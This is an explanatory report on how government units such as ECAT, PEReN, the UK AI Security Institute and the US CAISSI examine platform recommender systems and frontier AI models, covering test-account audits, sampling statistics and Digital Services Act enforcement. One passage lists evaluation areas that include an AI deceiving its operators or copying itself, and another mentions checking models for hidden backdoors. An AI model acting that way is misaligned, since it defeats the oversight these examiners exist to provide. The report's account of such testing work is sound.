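# How governments examine AI models and platform algorithms with their own technical staff

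## What government technical units are and what they examine

A government technical unit is a team of engineers and scientists who work for the state and examine algorithms or AI models directly, instead of relying on what companies report about them. Most units study either recommender systems or frontier models. Recommender systems choose and order what a user sees, for example on a video feed or a social network. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known units are the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), France's PEReN, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small US centre that has changed its name twice and is now called CAISSI.

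### Why a state would want its own examiners

The US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, contrasted this with the voluntary testing of AI. Part of the difference is practical, because an agency can buy a car but not a recommender system, which runs on the company's own servers, changes often and shows every user something different. An official who wants to know why a fourteen-year-old saw a particular video has to ask the company, which holds the code and the records of what it showed to whom, and employs most of the people who could explain them.

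The sponsors of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described an asymmetry of information between regulators and companies. They argued that regulators faced opaque systems and depended heavily on the goodwill of the companies they were supposed to regulate.

British ministers made a similar case about frontier models in AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard. Ministers added that some tests bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge, a reason that applies only to states. For example, an examiner has to know the right answer to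 judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work.

EU law requires independent audits of the largest platforms. A government that leaves the work to private auditors still needs someone in the administration who can tell a thorough audit from a poor one.

### How a recommender system ranks content

Large feeds mostly follow the same steps. The system first gathers candidates. A video platform may hold hundreds of millions of items, too many to assess each time someone opens the app, so a fast, rough filter picks out perhaps a thousand. These might be posts from accounts the user follows, videos similar to ones the user finished, or items popular among people with similar habits.

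A more careful model then predicts how this user would react to each candidate. From past behaviour it estimates the probability that the user will watch to the end, press "like", write a comment, share the item or swipe it away. The system multiplies each probability (p) by a weight (w) that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

The highest-scoring items go to the top. A final set of rules may remove banned material, break up runs of posts from one account and insert advertisements. The system then uses what the user does next as data for its next round of predictions.

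The weights strongly affect the order in which videos appear. Suppose a company gives a finished video 1 point and a comment 10. If a user has a 30% chance of finishing video A and a 2% chance of commenting on it, A scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Video B, with chances of 40% and 0.5%, scores 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, so A ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 2, A's score falls to 0.34 and B's to 0.41, so B ranks first. If people comment mostly when they are angry, the comment weight also affects how much anger-provoking content appears in the feed. Users see only the resulting order, not the weights.

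An examiner cannot determine how a system affects a given group of people from its code alone. The code may show the weights, but the probabilities come from a model that learned from the behaviour of millions of users. The examiner also needs the data or a way to observe the system in operation.

### What is different about a frontier model

A developer trains a frontier model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Because the company doesn't set these numbers by hand, it has no list of hand-set weights for an inspector to read. Nobody writes down in advance what the finished model will be able to do. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee distinguished frontier models, which can serve many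 purposes, from conventional tools, which perform a specific task.

Examiners therefore set the model tasks and record how it does, a procedure that the field calls an evaluation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave its new institute four areas to start with:

- abilities that would help someone commit a crime or build a weapon, such as skill in hacking or biology;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
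- the strength of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself.

The same document said that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities, and that the institute would never certify a system as "safe". The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances.

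A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The Commons committee warned that these models are difficult to control once a developer has released them.

### The units and their legal position

**PEReN** is the oldest of the four. The French government created the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (centre of expertise for digital regulation) by decree on 31 August 2020. According to the French Ministry of Culture, it answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, while the state's directorate for enterprise handles its administration and finances. PEReN lends data scientists to ministries and independent regulators that deal with digital platforms. In 2021, its first full year, it took on 25 projects. Its staff assessed how common bots were on Twitter, studied what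 YouTube offers and what people watch there, and worked on "black box" analysis, which examines an algorithm using only its inputs and outputs. By 2023, they had also begun to test generative AI, according to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023*.

PEReN cannot fine a company or order it to change anything, but it has a legal basis for automatically collecting publicly accessible data. The French government's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* (2025) extended the rules on this collection from online platforms to a wider class of digital services, and from experiments to public research.

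The **European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)** opened in April 2023 to support the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create and lets the European Commission investigate and fine them. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and works with DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department. ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026) lists two tasks, technical help with enforcement and research into the long-term effects of platforms' algorithms. Its staff inspect algorithmic systems, run technical tests and advise on how regulators and researchers can get data. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) write that the Commission alone supervises and enforces the largest platforms' duties on systemic risk, while ECAT contributes expertise.

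**AISI**, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests leading models before and after release, funds outside research and briefs policymakers. It grew out of a temporary body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told the House of Lords in her *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. Her ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, housed the institute and published its remit a week later. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

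AISI's founding document stated that it was not a regulator and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and that remains its position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a clause the government tabled in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

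**The US centre** began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. By 12 October 2026, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The name probably changed because President Trump had signed an order two weeks earlier telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial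 intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

The centre's tasks hardly changed with the second renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* repeats Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversary countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors. The list gives it no power to demand a model or block a release.

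Some regulators have built their own technical teams. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority began setting up a data, technology and analytics unit in 2018. Ofcom, the communications regulator, employs data scientists and engineers for its work under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act allows Ofcom to make a service demonstrate its algorithms in a live test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries with institutes modelled on AISI, including France and Japan. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* names Singapore as another early founder of a national testing body.

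### Advising, enforcing and researching

These bodies fill three separate roles, though public debate tends to treat them all as watchdogs. Enforcers decide whether a company has broken the law and what penalty it faces. Advisers do technical work that enforcers can rely on. Researchers study how systems behave, and their work need not lead to legal action.

Ofcom and the competition authority enforce rules, and their technical staff work in the same organisation as the officials who take the decisions. ECAT and PEReN advise and do research. For example, under an agreement with PEReN, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, can call on PEReN's staff to analyse data and source code and to audit algorithms during an investigation. PEReN says its annual report omits some projects, or describes them only loosely, because they are confidential.

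AISI also does research and advises, but no body can enforce its findings on frontier models. If ECAT's staff find that a feed pushes harmful videos to children, the Commission can open a case and eventually impose a fine. AISI's staff can tell the developer and brief ministers when a model's safeguards fail, but the developer decides what to do. The Commons committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action where public and company assessments of safety differ.

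CAISI also has a job that fits none of the three. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government and asks it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The small centre is therefore expected both to look for dangerous flaws in American companies' products and to defend those companies' interests abroad.

### Outside testing and inside access

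What an examiner can establish depends largely on what the examiner can reach, and on who has to agree.

| Kind of evidence | What the examiner works with | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of platforms | What the service shows to users or to test accounts, which imitate users | Nobody, though a platform's terms of use may forbid it |
| Data and documents under a legal order | Internal records, code, risk assessments | Nobody, but the company prepares the answer |
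| Inspection of the state's own algorithms | Code, data and case files | The agency that runs the system |
| Tests of what AI models can do | The model itself | The developer before release; nobody for an open-weight model |
| Experiments with people | Volunteers who use a model or a platform | The volunteers, and the developer if the model is unreleased |

Outside testing means studying a system only through what it returns to users. Its main advantage is independence, because the company does not choose what the examiner sees as long as it fails to recognise the test accounts. In the example of the two videos, an outside tester could establish that A ranks above B for a certain kind of user, and could repeat the test with many accounts to show that the pattern holds. The tester could only guess whether the cause is the weight on comments, the predictions or the choice of candidates. Someone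 with inside access could look up the weight, or have the company change it and watch the result, but would depend on the company to supply the right files and explain them honestly.

Examiners can have different levels of inside access to AI models. An examiner may only be able to enter prompts and read the model's replies, as a customer can. A developer can also provide an unreleased model, a version without its safeguards, or details of how it trained the model. The AI Security Institute reports having access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, all by agreement.

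Even complete access to a model does not reveal how much it would help a real person do something harmful. Researchers call this help "uplift" and can measure it by giving a task to people with the model and to others without it, then comparing the results. The methods are still unsettled. CAISSI released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on 24 November 2026.

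## Testing platforms from outside with test accounts and collected data

Examiners test a feed from outside by running an experiment. They make some of their test accounts behave differently from the rest and record whether the platform then shows them different content. Journalists, charities and academics worked this way before regulators did. For *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) gathered 300 studies in this field and selected 40 to read in full. Much of the paper reads like a manual for outside testing. They did the work at the Joint Research Centre, ECAT's parent body, but the paper gives their own views, not the Commission's.

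### The steps of a test

Panigutti and colleagues advise examiners to first choose something they can count, such as the number of harmful videos a feed recommends, and one thing to vary, such as how long an account spends on a certain type of video. "Does this app harm children?" is too broad to test, but examiners could test whether a 13-year-old's account receives more videos promoting extreme weight loss if it spends longer on videos about dieting.

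The examiners then create two groups of accounts that should differ only in the behavior being tested. If all the accounts that lingered on videos also had girls' names, the examiners couldn't tell whether the lingering or the name had changed the feed. The review describes an experiment by Boeker and Urman (2022), who built pairs of matching TikTok profiles to test the effects of language, location and different reactions to videos. Following another account influenced the recommendations most.

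Keeping test accounts separate takes some engineering. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, ran each account in its own isolated, automated browser with the language set to Kyrgyz. The machines were in Kyrgyzstan and used public network connections there. The researchers used each account only once so that its viewing history couldn't affect a later run.

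Each account also needs a script for what to search, watch and like. A simple script might like every video with a certain hashtag and scroll past the rest. *AutoLike* (2025) describes the scripts in earlier studies as often static in this way, whereas real viewers' interests shift as they watch. A researcher can instead operate the account by hand, which allows more judgement but takes far more time.

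While the script runs, the examiners record everything the platform recommends and where it appears. *Empire Amplifier* collected videos from YouTube's home page, its search results, the list beside each video and autoplay, which starts another video when one ends. A test that covered only the home page could miss a problem in autoplay.

Someone then has to label the recordings. It helps if the labellers do not know which group an account belongs to, because their expectations can affect borderline decisions. Labelling errors can shrink the measured gap between groups even when the error rates are the same in both. Suppose that 12% of the videos shown to one group and 4% of those shown to the other are harmful. If labellers catch 80% of harmful videos and wrongly flag 3% of harmless ones, they will report about 12.2% and 6.1%, a gap of about 6 percentage points instead of 8.

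The last step is to compare the accounts' feeds. Even identical accounts receive somewhat different videos, so examiners need to know how much feeds differ by chance before they can interpret a difference between two of them. Panigutti and colleagues recommend including profiles that do not interact with the content, as a baseline for measuring this variation.

### How many accounts are enough

The number of videos in a test can give a false impression of its precision. Suppose examiners run 20 accounts that linger on dieting videos and 20 control accounts that do not. Each account sees 500 videos, or 10,000 per group. Harmful videos make up 12% of what the first group sees and 4% of what the control group does.

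If all these videos were independent of one another, the 8-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. They are not independent, because a feed that has shown an account one harmful video is more likely to show it another. Statisticians describe this resemblance between videos from the same account with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when there is no resemblance and 1 when every video on an account is of the same kind. For m videos per account, the loss of information is the "design effect":

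design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 500 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26. The 10,000 videos in each group therefore count like about 385 independent ones. The margin of error follows from that smaller number:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 385 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 385) ≈ 0.038

That is 3.8 points, about five times the first figure. The examiners can still conclude that the lingering accounts saw more harmful content, with a plausible gap of 4.2 to 11.8 points. They could not have drawn that conclusion from a gap of 3 points, although the naive calculation would have made the difference look certain.

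Running the accounts for longer would hardly help. At 1,000 videos per account, the 20,000 videos in each group would provide as much information as 393 independent videos, and 20 accounts could never provide more than 400 videos' worth, however long they ran. Doubling the number of accounts would cut the margin to about 2.7 points. The margin also depends on the correlation, which examiners have to estimate from their own data. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the margin would be about 7.5 points, nearly as large as the gap.

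Automated tests can be large enough to make this a minor problem. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites a YouTube study by Haroon and colleagues that used 100,000 accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political positions. Regulators' published tests have been much smaller.

### Test accounts run for regulators

Ofcom first tried the method while the Online Safety Act was still a bill. It hired the research agency Revealing Reality to find out whether test accounts could show what children under 13 are likely to see. The agency's *Avatar Methodology Pilot study* describes 15 accounts on nine platforms, modelled on five real children aged 4 to 12. The researchers interviewed the children and obtained a few minutes of screen recording from each. They then used each account for 10 to 15 minutes a day for four weeks, following a schedule based on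 the corresponding child's habits.

They registered the accounts with the ages the children had given the platforms. A ten-year-old whom the report calls Oscar had signed up as an adult. The content shown to his account therefore reflects weak age checks as well as how the feed works.

The researchers coded each item red, amber, yellow or green, where red meant very likely to harm anyone and green meant unlikely to harm children. Some harmful items seemed to match a child's innocent interests. For example, one video looked like arts and crafts but showed creative ways to roll cannabis cigarettes. Potentially harmful content also appeared more often in short videos than in text or posts. The pilot used fewer than two accounts per platform on average, so these results are observations rather than estimates. The agency presented the pilot as a trial of the method.

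Restrictions on a regulator's test accounts can distort the results. To avoid contact with real children, the researchers stayed away from profiles with under 1,000 followers, posts with under 1,000 likes and anyone who appeared to be under 25. They could therefore imitate a child who mostly watches famous video makers, but not one who mostly swaps posts with friends. These rules distorted some platforms' results more than others, so Revealing Reality concluded that the method could not reliably compare platforms. If a regulator ranked apps by the harm its test accounts encountered, the ranking would partly reflect how much of each app the rules had put off limits.

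Ofcom also told the platforms about the pilot in advance and published a public notice. This was considerate, but it gave up some of the surprise that an outside test relies on, because a company that knows a test is coming can look for the test accounts.

Ofcom announced in its *Transparency notice* (2026) that its own researchers would run such tests regularly from summer 2026, with fictional users aged 13 to 17. It is also creating teenage and adult accounts on chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, to see whether the answers differ by type of user. It expected to finish the chatbot research by the end of the year.

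The French media regulator Arcom (2025) created eight fictitious profiles, six teenagers and two adults, to study eight platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Roblox. Each profile had an age, a sex, ten hashtags for its interests and five more for potentially problematic searches. Because the profiles searched for such material, the study shows more about what a curious teenager can reach than about what a feed recommends to someone who never searched for it.

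The same distinction matters for some much-quoted figures from Dublin City University. Debbie Ging, a professor at the university, described the research in ECAT's newsletter at ECAT's invitation (ECAT, 2024). Her team set up fake male accounts on YouTube Shorts and TikTok. Some sought out "manosphere" content, which promotes male grievance against women, and others looked only for generic male interests. All of them received toxic content within 26 minutes, and one received it within two. Toxic content made up 61.5% of recommendations on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok.

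These percentages combine accounts that looked for the material with accounts that did not, so they do not describe an ordinary boy's feed. The "toxic" label also covered far-right and conspiracy content. The result on speed is stronger evidence because it also held for the accounts with innocent interests.

### What ECAT publishes

Much of the research by ECAT's staff deals with recommender systems in general, not with particular companies. ECAT (2025) reported that a paper by four researchers won the best paper award at RecSys 2025, the main scientific conference on these systems. The researchers devised a method that uses viewers' feedback and watch time to limit unwanted recommendations and works with any recommender system.

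The underlying technique, conformal risk control, lets the designer set a ceiling on the average rate of harmful or unwanted recommendations. It then uses past cases to calculate how strict a filter must be to stay below that ceiling, with a small allowance for chance. The guarantee holds on average, provided that future users resemble past ones. In tests on a large dataset from a video platform, the method reduced unwanted content without making the recommendations less accurate.

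The study examined data rather than a live service, so it does not show whether any company's feed breaks the law. It could still help an enforcer, because a company that says it cannot reduce harmful recommendations without ruining its product would have to explain why a published method does not work for it.

At the same conference, Erasmo Purificato presented a plan for another ECAT project, which would examine how the images and sounds in YouTube videos relate to children's engagement with them. By 2026 the centre's work had expanded beyond feeds, and ECAT lists a Joint Research Centre study of how young people in the EU use and trust AI chatbots for emotional support.

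### Scraping, donated data and the French legal provision

Examiners can also collect data without imitating a user by scraping, which means using software to copy information from a platform's public pages. Jiang and colleagues scraped YouTube comments to examine whether moderation differed between left-leaning and right-leaning videos. They accounted for hate speech and each video's engagement, since either could explain a difference that looked like political bias. Panigutti and colleagues cite the study as a solid example.

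Scrapers tend to break when a site changes its layout, and platforms' terms of service often forbid them. Some companies instead offer an official data channel, or API, but they decide what it includes and may leave out what users saw.

Data donation avoids that problem by collecting data from users themselves. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their recommendations, or request their own data under EU privacy law and pass it on to researchers. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used real people's search results and recommendations to measure election misinformation on YouTube. Volunteers have genuine viewing histories, which scripts cannot reproduce. But they may differ from other users, and researchers cannot give two of them identical histories to isolate a cause. Recruiting volunteers also costs more than creating accounts.

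PEReN ran into the legal obstacles soon after it opened. One platform refused it access to an API meant for academic researchers, and other platforms' terms prohibited automated collection. The French government responded with an amendment to a bill on access to cultural works, which became law in October 2021. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° AC156* (2021), a platform cannot refuse PEReN an API that it offers to third parties, limit how much PEReN extracts from public databases, or invoke its terms of use. The right also covers public data visible only after logging in.

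PEReN may collect only the data it needs, and must destroy it when the work ends or within nine months of collection, whichever comes first. The government said the unit would study platforms, not individuals, and would not pass the collected data to regulators. Until the French government's 2025 decree, PEReN could collect data this way only to design and try out tools.

These safeguards protect citizens but weaken the data as evidence. A regulator that wants to act on something PEReN has noticed must gather its own proof. Once the data are gone, neither PEReN nor a company that disputes a published result can have the original records rechecked. The only remedy is to run the test again, and the platform may have changed by then.

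PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2021* describes "black box" tools that check an algorithm against a specific rule without trying to explain it fully. One rule comes from an EU regulation that requires online marketplaces and similar services to publish the main factors behind their rankings. If a holiday site's list omits photographs, an examiner could add photographs to a listing, change nothing else and see whether it rises in the ranking. Another check is whether a dominant platform places its own products above rivals'. Outside examiners can answer yes-or-no questions like these more easily than they can measure how much harm a feed does.

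PEReN's early work included a shared scraping tool and an audit of smartphone apps, according to the French trade publication ActuIA. Demand for the unit grew quickly, and in 2022 it had more than sixty projects, three times as many as in 2021, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2022*. PEReN reported that it later renewed an agreement to help the Commission apply the DSA and the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

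PEReN has more recently moved towards generative AI. According to *Faits marquants* (2026) by Arcep, the telecoms regulator, PEReN ran technical tests for an Arcep report on how AI services are becoming gateways to the internet. In 2025 the two bodies also studied what drives the energy use of prompts to several AI models (Arcep, 2026). Some of PEReN's projects are confidential, so outsiders can judge its methods better than its results.

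### Objections and replies

Companies tend to dispute tests that embarrass them, and some of their objections are sound. The campaign group People vs Big Tech published an investigation of political content on X and TikTok that relied on newly created accounts. TikTok replied that the investigation covered few accounts, a short period and a small set of posts, and that new accounts do not reflect how people typically experience the platform.

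More accounts and a longer test would answer the first complaint. The objection to new accounts is harder to answer, because scripted accounts, however many there are, have no friends on the platform and no years of viewing history. In Ofcom's pilot, many of the children spent several hours a day online, while the researchers imitating them stopped after 15 minutes.

Evidence from real users can fill part of the gap. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports Ofcom research which found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds met harmful content online within four weeks. Of these, 35% said they met it while scrolling their feeds. Surveys like this show how common the experience is, but they depend on memory and on each child's idea of harm. Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement report 2* avoids relying on memory by recording the websites and apps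 that 701 children aged 8 to 14 used on their own devices. However, a record that a child opened TikTok does not show which videos appeared there. Test accounts are still useful because they can show how a feed changes in response to a particular action.

Platforms also change while examiners are studying them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports "poor reproducibility and short-term validity of findings" in its full title. Running a control group at the same time protects the comparison, since an update should reach both groups, but the result can still go out of date. If a regulator relies on last year's test, the company will probably answer, perhaps correctly, that the system has since changed.

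Meßmer and Degeling add that some systems may be able to recognise test accounts and treat them differently. If a company showed these accounts less harmful content, the test would understate how much other users see. A test that found widespread harmful content would then be more trustworthy than one that found little.

Even a flawless test measures only exposure to harmful recommendations, not whether they harmed anyone. It also does not identify the cause inside the system, and different causes need different fixes. If test accounts that linger on videos receive more extreme dieting videos, the company may have given watch time too much weight, its model may have misjudged what young viewers want, or its first filter may have gathered too many such videos.

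CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights* proposes placing outside researchers inside social media companies, where they could use methods that only the companies have. The project had spent a year looking for one or more companies for a pilot and reported difficulties.

That experience supports the main argument for testing from outside, that it can go ahead when companies refuse to help. Anyone with the script can repeat the test, and a different result may show that the platform has changed. People vs Big Tech similarly argued, in reply to TikTok, that journalists and researchers had no other way to examine the algorithms without access to the companies' data.

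Outside tests can also check the official audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined audit reports required by the DSA and found that those for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms have different users. It also found that the auditors had overlooked how people experience the controls over their feeds. One of these controls, which the DSA requires, lets users choose recommendations that do not rely on a profile of them. An examiner could give two groups of accounts very different viewing histories, select that option on all of them and compare the feeds. If the feeds still differed according to those histories, the option would not be working as the law requires.

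## Company data and documents obtained under the Digital Services Act

A test with fake accounts can show that a feed recommends more and more dieting videos to accounts that show an interest in dieting, but not why. To find out, the European Commission can use the DSA to demand data, internal documents and explanations from the largest platforms, and it can fine those that mislead it. By December 2026, it had used such material in preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, but had not reached a final decision in any of those cases.

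The powers apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024). In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, which had 159.1 million users, as a very large search engine. Examiners can therefore use the Act, which was written mainly for platforms, to question the chatbot's maker.

### From written questions to access to the algorithm

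The Commission usually starts with written questions under Article 67 of the DSA. It can send a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or issue a formal decision, which the company must obey. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for a misleading answer to either. If a company ignores a formal decision, the Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Meta's revenue was just under $201 billion in 2025, according to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Hajdari, 2026), so its maximum fine for a misleading answer would be about $2 billion and its maximum daily penalty about $27 million.

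The European Commission lists eight requests to TikTok and eight to Meta between October 2023 and the end of 2024. On 2 October 2024, it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok how their recommender systems choose content.

Under Article 40 the Commission can also make a company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Explanations of testing are useful because platforms often try a change on a fraction of their users before adopting it. The results can show, for example, how a new feature affected the time teenagers spent in the app.

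How much a company's explanation reveals depends on the question. If an official asks which signals drive a feed, the company can truthfully answer that it uses viewing time, likes and shares, which is already public in its help pages. An engineer would ask for the weight on each signal, the dates the company changed it and the results of the experiment behind each change.

Article 69 lets Commission officials inspect a company's premises with outside experts, copy records, question staff and require explanations of its IT systems and algorithms on the spot. This gives the company less control over which files the examiners see.

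Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms to monitor whether a platform complies with the law. Examiners could use that access to check a company's summary against the underlying data. The Commission can also order a company to preserve documents, which matters because platforms keep changing their systems. It sent such an order to TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, and another to X in January 2025. The Commission's list of its main enforcement steps includes no inspections. In the feed cases, it has mostly relied on written questions and documents.

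### Ofcom's power to order a test

British law goes further on one point, because section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom specify a test, require the company to perform it and watch the results remotely as they appear. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

This kind of test could separate causes that look the same from outside the company. Ofcom could have a company rank the same thousand videos twice for a fictional 13-year-old, once with viewing time as a signal and once without. If the dieting videos ranked lower in the second run, viewing time would be at least part of the reason they ranked high in the first.

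The Commission might get a similar result by combining its rights to explanations and access, but the DSA does not explicitly empower it to order a particular test and watch it live. Ofcom has this power, but it is weakened because the company runs the test on its own equipment and gets a week's warning. Ofcom's engineers therefore have to check that they are watching the system real users get, for example by comparing the demonstration with what ordinary test accounts receive.

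### What the Commission has to prove

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks that their design and recommender systems create, including risks to mental health and to children. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A company can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody has proved that its service harmed a particular person. The DSA does not ban infinite scroll or any particular way of ranking videos.

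Company documents are good evidence of a bad risk assessment because examiners can compare what a company knew with what it wrote. For example, Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission, the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments for the two platforms, which anyone could have noticed by comparing the four reports, without access to code.

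In its case against the shopping platform Temu, the Commission also had evidence from outside the company. *The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, summarises the May 2026 decision to fine Temu €200 million. Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. A high percentage of the chargers bought in a mystery shopping exercise failed basic safety tests. Temu called the fine disproportionate.

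It is harder to prove that a company's protective measures do not work, because examiners need to know what happens to users who have the measure and what would have happened to them without it. The company may have run that comparison itself, in which case an order for its internal test results would be more useful than its policy documents.

### TikTok Lite and the X investigation

The quickest DSA case about social media concerned rewards for users, not the ranking of videos. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching and liking videos and for inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission worried that this would encourage compulsive use, especially by children.

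Officials asked TikTok for the risk assessment that the law required before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. The European Commission says that on 22 April it opened proceedings, demanded the information by formal decision and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and on 5 August the Commission accepted its binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission's strongest evidence was TikTok's failure to produce the assessment, and its examiners never had to show how the app affected people.

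The investigation of X has taken much longer. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about any further changes that year. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial APIs so that its staff could study how X moderates content and how accounts go viral. With that data, the staff could check X's explanations against what spread on the platform.

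They have not published the results. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, told the European Parliament that the Commission cannot comment on the findings of open investigations (Virkkunen, 2025, *Parliamentary question*). In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok and extended its older case on X to cover the platform's move to a recommender system based on Grok. It has published no preliminary finding on X's recommender, almost three years after the older case began.

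The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. According to Loyens & Loeff, the fine was for a blue checkmark that anyone could get without verification, an advertising repository that lacked transparency, and too little access to public data for researchers. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026.

### Addictive design on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission relied on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to several requests for information. It also reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts, including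 some on behavioural addiction.

The Commission's most specific criticism was that TikTok's assessment left out data on how long minors used the app at night and how often users opened it, both of which can indicate compulsive use. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender system.

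The company's spokesperson told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Five months later, on 10 July, the Commission reached much the same view of Facebook and Instagram. It preliminarily found that Meta had disregarded both information about minors' use of the platforms at night and the way optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Users could easily dismiss the time limits, including those that Meta switches on by default for teenagers. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make recommendations depend less on engagement. Hajdari calculates that the fine could exceed $12 billion if the Commission confirms its findings.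 Meta has the right to see the file and reply in writing.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) describes the evidence in the same words as the TikTok notice, apart from the company's name, so readers cannot tell from these descriptions whether one case is stronger than the other. Neither notice mentions test accounts, an inspection of code or ECAT. ECAT's staff may well have analysed some of the data, though, because their job is to give the Commission technical help with enforcement.

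The evidence on night-time use supports the claim about risk assessment better than the claim about addiction. If TikTok had figures on teenagers who were still scrolling at two in the morning and ignored them, its assessment was incomplete. But the figures do not establish that infinite scroll kept those teenagers awake, since teenagers who cannot sleep may pick up their phones. To support the causal claim, the Commission cites scientific research that it says shows such features "may lead to compulsive behaviour". A company could test this directly by switching off autoplay for a random group of users and comparing their night-time use with everyone else's. Neither notice mentions the results of such an experiment.

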